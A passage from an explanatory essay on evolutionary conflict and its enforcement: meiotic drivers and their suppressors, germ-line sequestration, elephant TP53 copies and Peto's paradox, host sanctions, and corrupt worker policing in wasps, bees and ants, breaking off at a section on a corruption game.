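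Experiments and field surveys support the same explanation. Scott and West cite experiments on two species of *Drosophila* in which suppressors evolved when an X-linked driver was present, and surveys of wild *D. simulans* in which populations with stronger sex-ratio drivers had stronger suppression. Suppression also worries engineers who build artificial drivers to spread useful genes, such as ones that stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Ågren and colleagues think that such a driver has the best chance of succeeding if suppressor mutations are somehow constrained, or if the driver harms its host less than suppression would.

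### Why crosses reveal hidden conflict

In a population where every individual has both a driver and its suppressor, broods look normal, which hides the conflict. A cross with another population can separate the two genes. Suppose the second population has neither gene, and one copy of the suppressor is enough to stop the drive. The first hybrids inherit one copy of each gene and still look normal. If they breed with the second population, a quarter of their offspring inherit the driver without the suppressor, and the drive reappears.

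In the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, for example, botanists rarely find male-sterile plants in wild populations, but crosses with its close relative *M. nasutus* produce them. These plants have mitochondria that cause male sterility but lack the nuclear genes that evolved alongside them to restore fertility. Scott and West take such results as evidence that species usually suppress their distorters.

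Crosses are weaker evidence of suppression when they reveal an ordinary driver. Presgraves and colleagues explain that a driver can also become invisible because every individual has two copies of it. A cross then pairs the driver with a non-driving version, which makes its effect visible again even if no suppressor ever existed. Madgwick and Wolf interpret such discoveries in almost the opposite way from Scott and West, as a sign that some drivers have spread to every individual and resisted suppression.

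This ambiguity doesn't affect male sterility or distorted sex ratios. A mitochondrial gene that prevents pollen from forming would still do so if every plant had it, and an X-linked driver would still have Y chromosomes to act against if every X chromosome carried it. If the wild population looks normal but a cross reveals the distortion, something in that population must have been suppressing it.

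### Drivers that escape

*Ancient gene drives* (2019) points out that some drivers have stayed at stable frequencies, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Biologists had once expected drivers either to spread to every individual or to disappear under suppression. Madgwick and Wolf put the age of *Segregation Distorter* at over one million years and that of the *t*-haplotype at over two million. Despite extensive searches, geneticists have found no confirmed suppressor of the *t*-haplotype or of an X-linked driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*.

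One possible reason some selfish genes lack suppressors is that inversions protect them. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* (2007) notes that selection for fair meiosis is strong among genes that recombine freely, but *Segregation Distorter* and the *t*-haplotype lie within complex inversions. Inversions explain how the parts of these drivers stay together better than they explain the lack of suppressors, because they do not stop genes on other chromosomes from evolving to suppress a driver.

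Madgwick and Wolf propose that the timing of the killing affects whether a suppressor benefits from blocking it. In meiosis, one cell divides into two sister cells, which then divide again. The first division puts the driver in one sister and its rival in the other. Suppose the driver's cell poisons its sister at this stage, and a suppressor works only inside the driver's cell. If an unlinked suppressor ends up in the driver's cell, it saves the other sister, which does not carry the suppressor. If it ends up in the other sister, it cannot block the poison and dies with that cell. Either way, it does not save its own copies. Madgwick and Wolf therefore expect ancient drivers to kill at this stage, although the existing evidence cannot show whether they do.

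Suppression can also weaken after it has evolved. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over the transposons that spread by copying themselves through RNA. According to Ågren and colleagues, its genome now contains more DNA left by transposons than some related species have in their entire genomes.

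## Can competition be prevented instead of punished?

Workers that eat eggs and genes that silence drivers act against cheats that already exist. A collective can also prevent cheating by leaving its members little to gain from it, as fair meiosis does by giving each gene copy an equal chance of being passed on. Growing from a single cell, as most animals do, has a similar effect because it removes most of the genetic differences that cells could compete over.

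### Starting from one cell

Suppose a mutation makes cells multiply faster than their neighbours but contribute less to the body, and 1 per cent of parents' reproductive cells carry it. If each offspring grows from one cell, 1 per cent of offspring consist entirely of mutant cells and the rest start with none. All-mutant bodies do badly because they have no cooperative cells to exploit, so selection among bodies removes the mutation.

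If each offspring instead starts from 100 cells picked at random, the chance that all 100 are normal is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent of offspring start with at least one mutant, usually only one or two. These bodies work almost as well as mutant-free ones, so selection among bodies hardly acts against the mutation, while inside them the mutants outgrow their neighbours. When a body starts from *N* random cells, 1/*N* of the genetic variation lies between bodies, where selection favours cooperation. The rest, which is 99 per cent when *N* is 100, lies within bodies, where selection favours the mutants.

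*Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) reports that multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times. In most cases the cells can still live and reproduce alone. Bodies with several kinds of sterile cell, and whose cells depend completely on the group, have evolved only where the group forms by cell division. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, free-living cells instead crawl together and build a stalk topped with spores. The cells in a natural group have an average relatedness of 0.98, but selfish variants can still spread by forming more than their share of the spores and leaving other cells to form the stalk, which dies.

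However, an animal that grows by cell division does not have to start as a single cell. *Hydra* buds off small copies of itself, and many anemones, sea stars and flatworms can split in two. Some strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduce only by splitting. Laboratories have kept these strains for decades, and the worms seem to function as well as sexual ones. Occasional sexual reproduction may be enough for most such species, since even a rare single-cell stage makes the cells of a body nearly identical again.

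Single-cell starts may also have evolved for other reasons. Sexual reproduction needs one, because an egg and a sperm have to fuse. In the model from *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles*, releasing single cells is often the best strategy because it keeps the parent group as large as possible. A single-cell start reduces conflict whatever its origin, but if that effect is only a by-product, it does not count as enforcement under Ågren and colleagues' definition.

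### Setting aside the germ line

A mutant cell that appears while the body is growing could still gain if its descendants became eggs or sperm. Many animals prevent this by setting aside their germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. Mutations that arise later in the rest of the body then die with it. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* separates its germ line after only four cell divisions. If a researcher removes those cells, the worm develops normally but never produces eggs or sperm.

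Some colonial sea squirts do not separate germ cells from body cells early in development. When two of their colonies fuse, certain cell lineages can produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the rest of the shared body.

Leo Buss argued that conflict among cells led the germ line to separate early. If a mutation made a cell lineage commit to the germ line before the normal time of separation, that lineage would supply the eggs and sperm, and the offspring would inherit early separation. The trait would then spread as long as it did no serious harm to development. But the first animals probably had few cells, and therefore few mutations to guard against. Howe and colleagues suggest that a germ line first evolved because dividing work among cells made the body more productive, and that conflict may have shifted its separation earlier as larger bodies evolved.

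*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Species with an early germ line had more cell types than other species with the same number of cells. Always starting each generation from a single cell predicted neither the number of cells nor the number of cell types.

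The first result fits Buss's argument, but it rests on very few evolutionary events. According to the analysis, early separation evolved once in animals, where it was later lost twice, and once in a group of green algae. The result also doesn't show that less conflict was the cause. An early germ line may also have made development more flexible, because the other cells no longer had to remain able to produce eggs and sperm.

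### Mitochondria from one parent

Mitochondria can also compete within a cell. If a sperm and an egg each contributed mitochondria, two unrelated populations would share the fertilised cell, and selection would favour whichever outcompeted the other, even if that harmed the cell. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents this competition.

Biologists cannot easily test whether this rule evolved to prevent conflict. The conflict should have been worst in early species whose two sex cells were the same size, since each would have brought a similar number of mitochondria. But Ågren and colleagues point out that all living species of that kind seem to have the rule already, so biologists have none without it to use as a comparison.

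The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has sex cells of equal size, in two mating types called plus and minus. Its offspring inherit their chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, from the plus parent and their mitochondria from the minus parent. The cell eliminates the minus parent's chloroplasts and the plus parent's mitochondria at different times and by different mechanisms. A single accident of cell biology would not readily produce two opposite rules. Ågren and colleagues suggest that selfishness, and then its suppression, evolved separately in chloroplasts and mitochondria.

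Inheritance from one parent ends one conflict but creates another, since it is also the reason some mitochondrial genes gain by making plants male-sterile.

### Cells that destroy themselves

Starting from a single cell and setting aside the germ line early don't stop mutant cells from multiplying inside a body. Cancer cells normally die with their host and leave no lasting descendants, but selection within the body still favours them. Each cancer has to evolve from scratch against defences that have been evolving for many generations.

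One such defence is apoptosis, in which a damaged cell destroys itself. The protein p53, encoded by the gene *TP53*, triggers apoptosis in response to DNA damage. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement, because the mechanism that stops a cell from cheating is inside the cell that might cheat. Like a skin cell's sterility, this self-destruction depends on kinship between cells. In mammalian blood, a related safeguard means that many cancer-promoting mutations also make a stem cell more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides.

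Elephants are the usual example of strong self-enforcement. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (2015) reported that African elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53*, where humans have one. After a dose of radiation, 14.6 per cent of elephant white blood cells destroyed themselves, compared with 7.2 per cent of human ones. The figure was 2.7 per cent in people who are prone to cancer because they were born with a fault in one of their two versions of the gene. Cancer killed an estimated 4.8 per cent of elephants, against 11 to 25 per cent of people.

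Only one of the elephant's copies of *TP53* is full-length, but Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that elephant cells need the 19 shortened copies for their heightened response to DNA damage. They also found that adding these copies to other species' cells made those cells more sensitive to damage. Preston, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, put one shortened copy into human bone-cancer cells, and the cells destroyed themselves even when they had no working *TP53* of their own. The effect was weaker than that of the full-length elephant protein and about the same as that of human p53 cut off at the same point.

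Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that selection for cancer resistance explains why elephants have so many copies of TP53. The ancestral retrogene copy encoded only 157 amino acids, down from 390, before it began to multiply in elephants, and 14 of the 19 copies now encode 88 or fewer. Nunney found no convincing sign of selection on those stretches, and the accumulation of copies is consistent with chance duplication.

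He also calculated how much extra protection an elephant needs. In his model, the lifetime risk of a cancer is

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)^*M*,

where *C* is the number of stem cells in the tissue, *u* the mutation rate per division, *k* the number of divisions a year, *T* the number of years and *M* the number of mutations that it takes to start the cancer. With his figures for bowel cancer in an elephant, *ukT* is about 0.019, so each additional mutation required cuts the risk roughly fiftyfold. To keep the risk that its small ancestor had, an elephant needs *M* to rise by about 3.6. Two more genes that suppress tumours would roughly achieve this, because a cell has to lose both versions of each gene. The model therefore gives no reason to expect 19.

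The laboratory results and Nunney's analysis are compatible if one or a few copies help to kill damaged cells and the others spread by chance. Elephants may not depend on cell suicide alone, since according to *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses*, their cells may also stop dividing while they repair damaged DNA. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, discuss evidence that bowhead whales owe their resistance to cancer largely to superior DNA repair. Repair prevents competition earlier than cell suicide does because it stops the mutant from arising, and it also saves the cell.

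### Do larger animals get more cancer?

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that large, long-lived animals do not have far more cancer than small, short-lived ones, as they should if every cell were equally likely to start one. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives Peto's rough formula, in which risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, so the formula predicts that a human's risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times a mouse's.

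Early comparisons found no link between body size and cancer across species. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found that larger species had more cancer. It modelled the number of tumours in each species instead of the percentage of animals affected. Among birds and mammals, however, the lineages whose body size had evolved fastest had less cancer than expected for their present size. In the model, an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

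Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto's paradox never required cancer risk to be completely unrelated to body size, and that a modest increase with size is still far below what would be expected from the number of cells. Simons (2025) made the same argument in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. Compton and colleagues also objected to using the speed of size evolution as a sign of better cancer defences, because a lineage that shrank quickly scores as highly as one that grew quickly.

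The link between body size and cancer is itself uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several zoo datasets and found that larger mammals had slightly more malignant tumours but slightly fewer deaths from cancer. To test how much the results depended on the number of animals examined in each species, often only a few dozen, they shuffled those numbers among species. The link between size and malignant tumours in mammals remained significant in 42 of 50 trials. They regard the paradox as unresolved, partly because zoo animals may not get cancer at the same rates as wild ones.

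These groups disagree about whether cancer rises slightly with size, but they all expect large animals to get much less cancer than they would if risk depended only on cell number. Size has a clearer effect within a species, where individuals have similar defences. Taller people get more cancer, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that deaths from cancer increase with size among dog breeds. Larger species have therefore probably evolved stronger cancer suppression, though the comparisons cannot show how much of that suppression comes from cell suicide.

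### Control by a host

Unlike the police in a bee colony, which could lay eggs themselves, a plant that controls the bacteria in its roots does not compete with them for places in the next generation of bacteria.

Legumes such as peas and beans house bacteria in small swellings on their roots called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. A strain that converts less nitrogen saves energy and could outgrow its rivals. But the plant sends more nutrients to productive nodules, which leaves unproductive bacteria short of food. Biologists call this a host sanction.

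Some wasps lay their eggs in a fig without pollinating it, and the tree can punish them by dropping the fig with the larvae still inside. Ågren and colleagues report that wasps pollinate more often in the fig species that drop unpollinated figs most readily. Similarly, in social wasps and bees, fewer workers try to lay eggs in species with more effective policing.

The bobtail squid harms the dark strains among its luminous bacteria, and it also keeps most other species of bacteria out of its light organ. The bacteria in the organ show almost no selfish behaviour, even though they do not pass from parent to offspring. Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single organism.

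Hosts can also prevent competition by keeping out rival strains. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food, usually a single strain in each colony. Frank describes an experiment in which Bot and colleagues gave groups of ants fungus from their own colony or from another. The ants always tended their own fungus, but they chewed up fungus from some other colonies. Mixed strains would probably compete with each other and produce less food.

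### When does a host gain by taming its partners?

Frank uses the term "domestication" for a host's control over its symbionts, the organisms that live with or inside it. He describes two methods. A host can block a harmful act, for example by stopping symbionts from moving through its body towards the eggs, where they would disrupt the host's development. It can also leave symbionts free to act but randomise which of them pass to its offspring. Symbionts then gain nothing by competing, and over many generations they should evolve to compete less.

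Blocking fights among symbionts helps a host at once, while randomising their transmission helps only after less aggressive symbionts evolve. Suppose fighting reduces a host's offspring from 100 to 70, and either method reduces them by 2 per cent. A host that blocks the fighting has 98 offspring, so the gene for blocking spreads immediately. A host that randomises transmission has only about 69, because its symbionts have inherited a tendency to fight and still do. Less aggressive symbionts may eventually evolve, but if they can move between hosts, they also benefit hosts that don't randomise. Hosts that randomise then have 98 offspring, compared with 100 for the others, so the gene for randomising is at a disadvantage at both stages.

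Frank concludes that randomising can evolve only if groups of hosts compete strongly enough with each other. If related hosts share symbionts for long enough, the symbionts can become less competitive, and the group can then out-produce other groups. Genes that restore fair meiosis, by contrast, benefit from the first generation.

In 1987, Rolf Hoekstra had pointed out the same difficulty with explaining why mitochondria are inherited from one parent. Preventing mixing does not make a cell's present mitochondria any less selfish. Frank describes two ways the cell could still benefit immediately. Preventing mixing may keep out parasites that would enter with the other parent's mitochondria, or it may avoid extra competition if mitochondria compete harder against unrelated ones.

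Insects that pass symbionts through their eggs could separate the symbionts destined for the eggs from the rest, much as an animal separates its germ line from its other cells. If the host sets aside a small random group for the eggs early in its development, the remaining symbionts can spread their genes only by helping the host, which helps their relatives in the eggs. Paul Buchner's 1965 survey of insect symbionts described host lineages that had confined transmission to progressively smaller groups of symbionts. Frank treats this evidence as anecdotal, and not all insects have this separation.

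### Cost, evasion and trust

Policing requires effort for as long as cheats keep appearing, and it can decay once it has made them rare, as in the model of the squid. A single-cell start does not decay this way, because sexual reproduction maintains it. But prevention has drawbacks too, even when nobody would have cheated. A body that begins as one cell is small and vulnerable at first. An animal that sets its germ line aside early cannot replace it if it is lost, whereas *Hydra* keeps stem cells that can produce both germ cells and the rest of the body. A low threshold for cell suicide presumably kills some cells that would never have become cancerous, and *How elephants beat cancer* lists the drawbacks of extra *TP53* copies among the open questions.

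A cheat can evade police by changing how it looks or behaves, but no such change gets a mutant cell round a single-cell start, because its descendants still begin life in a body made only of mutants. It needs access to another body, which the sea squirt lineages get when colonies fuse and a few contagious tumours get by spreading between hosts. Cell suicide is much easier to evade, because the machinery sits inside the cell it is supposed to kill, and that cell's own mutations can disable it. Preston and colleagues note that *TP53* is mutated in more than 70 per cent of the bone cancers they studied. Backup genes make such escapes rarer, as Nunney's formula shows, but do not rule them out.

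Police also have to recognise cheats, and they may gain by treating some of them leniently. Development from a single cell requires no such judgement, because every cell lineage passes through the same stage. Host sanctions do require it, since a legume has to detect which nodules are productive. But the legume has no stake in which strain of bacteria wins as long as it gets its nitrogen. The sanctions serve the plant, and the bacteria benefit only if they are useful to it.

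A lottery needs no judgement either, but members can still try to rig it, as meiotic drivers do. Even this form of prevention therefore depends partly on policing by suppressors.

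## How does policing fail or turn against the group?

Some cheats escape because the police do not recognise them. In other collectives, the police catch cheats but also cheat. A few police even kill the queen or the cell they normally defend.

### Honeybees that pass for queens

Honeybee workers recognise each other's eggs by chemical cues on the surface, so a worker could protect her eggs from policing by making them smell like the queen's. A few rare lineages, which biologists call anarchistic, seem to do this. Their workers lay eggs while the colony still has a queen. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that these bees produce more of one of the queen's pheromones than other workers do. Their eggs also carry high levels of esters like those on the queen's eggs, which presumably helps the eggs survive.

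In the first such colony that Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described, in 1994, the daughters of one of the queen's mates produced most of the workers' sons. The other workers were therefore raising their half-sisters' sons in place of the queen's sons, who were more closely related to them.

Even slight success at evading policing makes it worthwhile for workers to lay eggs. In Wenseleers and colleagues' honeybee model, a worker lineage whose eggs survived a tenth as often as the queen's would have about 60 times the survival rate needed to make laying worthwhile.

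Research on the common wasp suggests one possible reason anarchists are so rare. In that species, a single hormone appears to control both fertility and the signals with which a queen marks her eggs. A worker that could disguise her eggs would probably also smell fertile, and her nestmates might attack her for it. Selection could in principle separate the two signals, so this protection may not be permanent.

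### The Cape bee clone

Anarchist honeybee workers evade policing and produce sons, which leave the colony to mate. Cape honeybee workers that evade policing produce near-clonal daughters instead, and these can stay in the nest and lay eggs too. If each left only ten laying daughters, a single intruding worker would have 1,000 great-granddaughters.

Around 1990, beekeepers in South Africa moved Cape colonies north into the range of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. A clone descended from one Cape worker has since spread through *scutellata* colonies. Cape workers can copy the secretions of several of a queen's glands, and their hosts treat them as "false queens". The parasites do little of the colony's work, so it dwindles as its own workers die, and the survivors move to another nest. Ågren and colleagues note that worker lineages that escape policing can collapse colonies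 and devastate apiaries.

The hosts do police Cape workers' eggs, but their recognition of eggs is imperfect. Holland and colleagues point out that honeybees miss some eggs laid by intruders and some laid by their own nestmates. Such errors do little harm when the surviving eggs become males, but they can be disastrous when each egg becomes another egg-layer.

### A tumour that outlives its host

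Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that spreads when they bite each other. The tumour cells all descend from a single devil that died long ago. They had escaped the controls on cell division in that animal's body, and in each new host they must also escape an immune system that should reject them as foreign tissue.

Immune systems recognise foreign tissue largely by cell-surface molecules called MHC. Ågren and colleagues attribute the tumour's spread to low MHC diversity, which would make one devil's cells look much like another's. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because devils can reject skin grafts from each other. Hannah Siddle and colleagues reported in 2013 that the tumour cells display hardly any MHC molecules, so the immune system has little to recognise.

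The disease has threatened devils with extinction. They now seem to be evolving resistance, but only through the deaths of animals that lack it.

### Wasps that police and lay

In *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed eight colonies with infrared cameras for 16 hours each. They first emptied the comb in which the wasps rear males and new queens so they could follow every new egg. A wasp eating an egg keeps her head in the cell for about 40 seconds, whereas a routine inspection takes about three.

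Workers laid 237 eggs and queens laid 222. Within 16 hours of the start of each trial, 215 of the workers' eggs had disappeared but only 9 of the queens'. In the average colony, the queen did about half of the policing and the workers did the rest.

Tree wasp queens usually mate once, so relatedness gives these workers no reason to police. Recordings suggested that some workers may police to favor their own eggs. Workers tried to lay 299 times, and 54 times another worker grabbed the layer and tried to sting her or push her off the cell. In five of these attacks, all in the two colonies where workers laid the most eggs, the attacker had just laid an egg herself.

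Wenseleers and colleagues proposed the term "corrupt worker policing" for this behaviour, by analogy with police officers who abuse their authority for personal gain. The evidence was still slight. They had not marked the workers individually, so they could tell that an attacker also laid eggs only if the camera had followed her from one act to the other. They saw egg-laying workers attack rivals but could not show that these workers ate their rivals' eggs.

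Bonckaert, Tofilski and colleagues (2010) filled that gap for a related species, *Dolichovespula norwegica*, in *Co-occurrence of three types of egg policing in the Norwegian wasp*. They glued a numbered tag to every worker in four colonies and recorded 264 hours of video. Queens laid 323 eggs and workers laid 102. Wasps ate 47 of the workers' eggs and 37 of the queens'.

Tagged workers ate 21 of those 47 worker-laid eggs, and egg-laying workers ate 13 of the 21. Only about 8 per cent of workers laid eggs, so on average a layer ate roughly 19 times as many of these eggs as a non-layer. Queens ate another 13 and never ate their own eggs.

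The layers' policing still helped the queen. A layer that ate another worker's egg then laid her own in the cell in only 4 of the 13 cases. The queen refilled the cell in another 4, a different worker did so once, and 4 cells stayed empty until the end of the trial. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* reports that workers' sons make up 3 per cent of adult males in the Norwegian wasp and 10 per cent in the tree wasp.

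Corrupt police may also have a reason to be less thorough than honest ones. Bonckaert and colleagues suggest that a worker that lays eggs would run too high a risk of destroying her own if she removed every worker's egg. This could help explain why more than half of the workers' eggs in the colonies they studied survived the first day.

### Ants that attack rivals for the succession

Workers can also gain from policing if it improves their chances of breeding later. Colonies of the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* have a single queen that mates once, and workers do not reproduce while she is present. If she disappears, the workers fight, and a few high-ranking ones begin to lay eggs.

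*Regulation of worker reproduction in ants* (Brunner, 2010) describes an experiment on 16 colonies of this ant whose workers were individually marked with thin copper wire. In eight colonies, the experimenters removed the queen and left almost all the workers together. They split the other eight in half, leaving one half without a queen. Within about a month, workers in the queenless groups had started to lay eggs. Two weeks later, the experimenters returned the queens or reunited the halves, then watched each colony for five hours over ten days.

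In the colonies that had stayed together, the former egg-layers mostly boxed and bit one another, and all the ants attacked survived. In the colonies whose halves had been apart, workers from the half with the queen pinned the egg-layers down and dragged them about, killing a median of one per colony. If the ants were policing only fertility, the attacks should have been similar, because both treatments created a few egg-layers in a colony that now had a queen.

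Brunner proposes that the workers have a rank order even when a queen is present and nobody fights. Splitting a colony leaves some high-ranking workers with the queen while their subordinates begin to breed in the other half. When the halves meet, the high-ranking workers attack those subordinates. Two other results support this explanation. In five of seven colonies, workers that later became dominant had already been in closer contact with the queen. In an earlier experiment, the ants that attacked egg-layers were the ones that became fertile when the queen was removed again.

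A similar pattern in another ant, *Platythyrea punctata*, shows why such evidence should be interpreted carefully. Workers of this species produce daughters without mating, and all the workers in a colony are normally clones. Brunner and colleagues split six colonies, reunited them and then removed the established breeders. The workers that had most actively attacked extra egg-layers were again the ones that later had active ovaries.

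But a clone gains nothing genetically by breeding in place of an identical nestmate. The fights may instead ensure that the most fertile worker takes over, which would benefit the colony. They may also persist because occasional sex, or the adoption of workers from other colonies, makes some nestmates genetically different. So an enforcer that later takes the position it was guarding does not necessarily harm the group.

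### How to tell enforcement from competition

Ågren and colleagues use the term by-product enforcement for egg-eating that evolved purely as competition and helps the colony by accident. An observer cannot tell it from true enforcement by measuring the colony's output, which may rise in either case. Other observations are more useful:

| Observation | Expected from competition alone | Expected from enforcement | Found in wasps and bumblebees |
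|---|---|---|---|
| Who eats the eggs | Workers that lay or soon will | Workers that never lay as well | Both, but layers more often |
| Whose eggs they eat | Any rival's, including the queen's | Mostly other workers' | Mostly other workers' |
| What happens to the emptied cell | The eater lays in it | Anyone may lay in it | The eater laid in 4 of 13 (Norwegian wasp) |
| What happens when cells are plentiful | Less egg-eating, if cells are what workers compete for | No change | Much egg-eating in combs that began empty |

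*Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing* (Zanette, Miller and colleagues, 2012) provides the strongest evidence for competition. The team watched ten *Bombus terrestris* colonies for a total of 133.5 hours late in the season, when workers lay eggs, and recorded 211 acts of egg-eating. Workers laid 69 per cent of the eggs, but only about 7 per cent of those escaped being eaten. The team dissected 22 egg-eating workers and found active ovaries in 17, compared with 36 of 96 workers not seen eating eggs.

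Zanette and colleagues also tested some other explanations. Workers' eggs hatched about as often as the queen's (58 and 61 per cent), so the bees were not clearing away dead eggs. An earlier experiment had found that worker reproduction does this species little or no harm, so policing it would bring little benefit. They concluded that policing in bumblebees almost certainly began as competition between workers.

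Zanette and colleagues saw egg-eating only in cells that held workers' eggs, though, even at a stage of the season when the queen was laying almost nothing but males. Competition alone does not easily explain this. The bumblebee queen mates once, so a worker gains 0.125 in relatedness by replacing another worker's egg with her own, but 0.25 by replacing one of the queen's male eggs. A purely selfish egg-laying worker should therefore prefer to eat the queen's eggs.

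The tree wasp workers' sparing of the queen's eggs has a simpler explanation. More than half of the eggs the queen lays in the large cells are female, so a worker that ate them would often destroy a full sister. This explanation does not work for the bumblebees, whose workers may spare the queen's eggs because she would retaliate or because they respond to a simple cue that marks an egg as hers.

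Competition also poorly explains the timing of egg-eating. The bumblebees in Holland and colleagues' experiment ate workers' eggs before their own colony's workers had begun to lay, when removing a rival's egg brings no immediate advantage. Defence against intruders would explain this better, although Zanette and colleagues had thought intruders too rare for this to be the reason.

A more decisive experiment would stop some workers from laying without otherwise changing their behaviour. If they kept eating other workers' eggs at the same rate for the rest of the season, reducing competition for their own eggs could not be the immediate reason. The experiment still would not show how the behaviour first evolved, since workers may follow a rule that once served a different purpose.

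Competition and enforcement may be successive stages of the same behaviour. The ancestors of honeybees probably resembled bumblebees, and their queens likely mated only once. If egg-eating began in those ancestors as competition, it already existed when honeybee queens evolved to mate with many males. From then on, workers that never laid eggs would also have gained by eating other workers' eggs.

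### When workers kill their queen

Worker policing in these species mostly protects the queen's share of reproduction, but Brunner notes that workers in some annual insect societies attack and kill the queen towards the end of the breeding season. Kevin Loope reported in 2015 that in the North American wasp *Dolichovespula arenaria*, workers do this mainly in colonies where they are closely related to each other.

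High relatedness among workers usually favours cooperation, but it can also give them a reason to kill the queen and raise their own and each other's sons in place of hers. The colony then loses any further new queens, because only she can produce them, and a worker is related to these by 0.75 if the queen mated once. Suppose the colony will raise the same number of young either way, and that without the queen they will all be other workers' sons. A worker that does not lay eggs then gains from killing the queen only if new queens would have made up less than a quarter of the brood still to be raised. The threshold is higher for a worker that will have sons of her own.

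If the queen has mated twice or more, a worker that does not lay eggs never gains by this calculation. Other workers' sons are then no more closely related to that worker than the queen's sons are, and she also loses the new queens.

This explains why the danger should be greatest late in the season, when the queen has already produced most of her daughters. Loope's evidence is correlational, since it is hard to change how closely related the workers in a wild colony are. In this species the queen is the one known to eat workers' eggs, so workers that kill her remove both a rival and the individual that polices them.

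### Defence genes that kill the cell

Bacteria carry genes that defend them against viruses, and some of these genes kill a cell that loses them. A restriction-modification system consists of two enzymes that recognise the same short sequence of DNA. One cuts DNA at that sequence, and the other chemically marks the sequence in the cell's own DNA, which prevents the cut. Viral DNA usually arrives without the mark, so the first enzyme destroys it.

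If a cell loses the genes for both the marking enzyme and the cutting enzyme, it makes no more of either, and each division halves what is left. The marking enzyme has to protect almost every target in newly copied DNA, because a single cut can be fatal. A six-letter sequence occurs by chance about once in every 4,096 letters, or roughly 1,000 times in a chromosome of four million letters. If the marking enzyme reaches 99 per cent of those sites, about ten remain open to attack. The cell's descendants therefore tend to die within a few generations.

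Ichizo Kobayashi and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 1995 with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can gain or lose. A plasmid carrying a restriction-modification system was hard to displace from a population because cells that lost it died. Kobayashi argued that such systems behave like selfish elements and may have spread partly for this reason, not only because they protect cells from viruses.

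Killing a cell does not itself make new copies of the genes, so they benefit only if the cells that take over the dead cell's food and space are likely to carry them. A surviving cell with the genes may also keep spending resources on a defence after the viruses that made it useful have gone.

Defence genes and selfish elements also exchange parts. In a 2020 review, Eugene Koonin and colleagues compared these shared parts to guns for hire. For example, CRISPR is a bacterial defence that stores fragments of viral DNA and uses them to recognise later attacks. The enzyme that inserts those fragments seems to come from a transposon. Some transposons have in turn acquired parts of CRISPR and use them to find places to insert themselves. A mechanism that recognises and cuts DNA can therefore serve a cell or a parasite, depending on which genes it helps to transmit.

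### Which shared interest was missing?

The Cape clone and the devil tumour depend little on the survival of any one colony or animal, because they can move to another before it dies. Anarchistic bees need their colony to raise their sons, but when those sons displace the queen's, the anarchistic bees gain and most of their nestmates lose.

An enforcer's interests may only partly match the group's. Egg-laying wasp and bumblebee workers benefit, as the queen does, from removing other workers' eggs, but unlike her, they don't benefit from removing their own. *Temnothorax* workers that attack early breeders keep order for the current queen, but they also compete to succeed her. Wasp workers that kill their queen shared her interest in producing daughters, but that interest disappears as the season ends. Restriction-modification genes and their cell both benefit when a virus dies, but only the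 genes benefit from making the cell unable to survive without them.

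## Who polices the police?

An enforcer that also cheats needs protection from other enforcers, which strength can provide. Frank's basic model leaves out differences in strength by giving every group member the same vigour. When he let vigour vary in 1996, small differences shifted nearly all the policing to the strongest members.

### Why policing falls to the strong

Frank assumed that differences in vigour come from the environment and not from genes, and that each individual can adjust its policing to its own strength. At equilibrium everyone is equally competitive, but an individual whose vigour exceeds the average by *δ* polices with an effort of

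*a* = *a*\* + *δ*/*c*,

where *a*\* is the group's average effort and *c*, as before, is the vigour that each unit of policing uses up. Dividing by *c* means that a small difference in strength makes a large difference in effort when policing is cheap.

In Frank's example, *c* is 0.1 and the average effort is 0.75. Half of the group is 7.5 per cent stronger than average and the other half is 7.5 per cent weaker. The stronger individuals then police with an effort of 0.75 + 0.075/0.1 = 1.5, and the weaker ones don't police at all. An individual's effort can exceed 1, although the group's average cannot. If *c* were 0.5, the same difference in strength would raise or lower effort by only 0.15.

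The strong get no reward for policing. They start with a vigour of 1.075 and use 0.15 of it on policing, which leaves 0.925, the same as the weak have, so everyone ends up with the same fitness. For larger differences in strength, Frank expected a cut-off below which individuals do no policing, but he had no proof.

So concentrated policing is harmless in this model, but the model excludes the obvious abuse, in which strong members use their strength to escape being policed.

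### The corruption game

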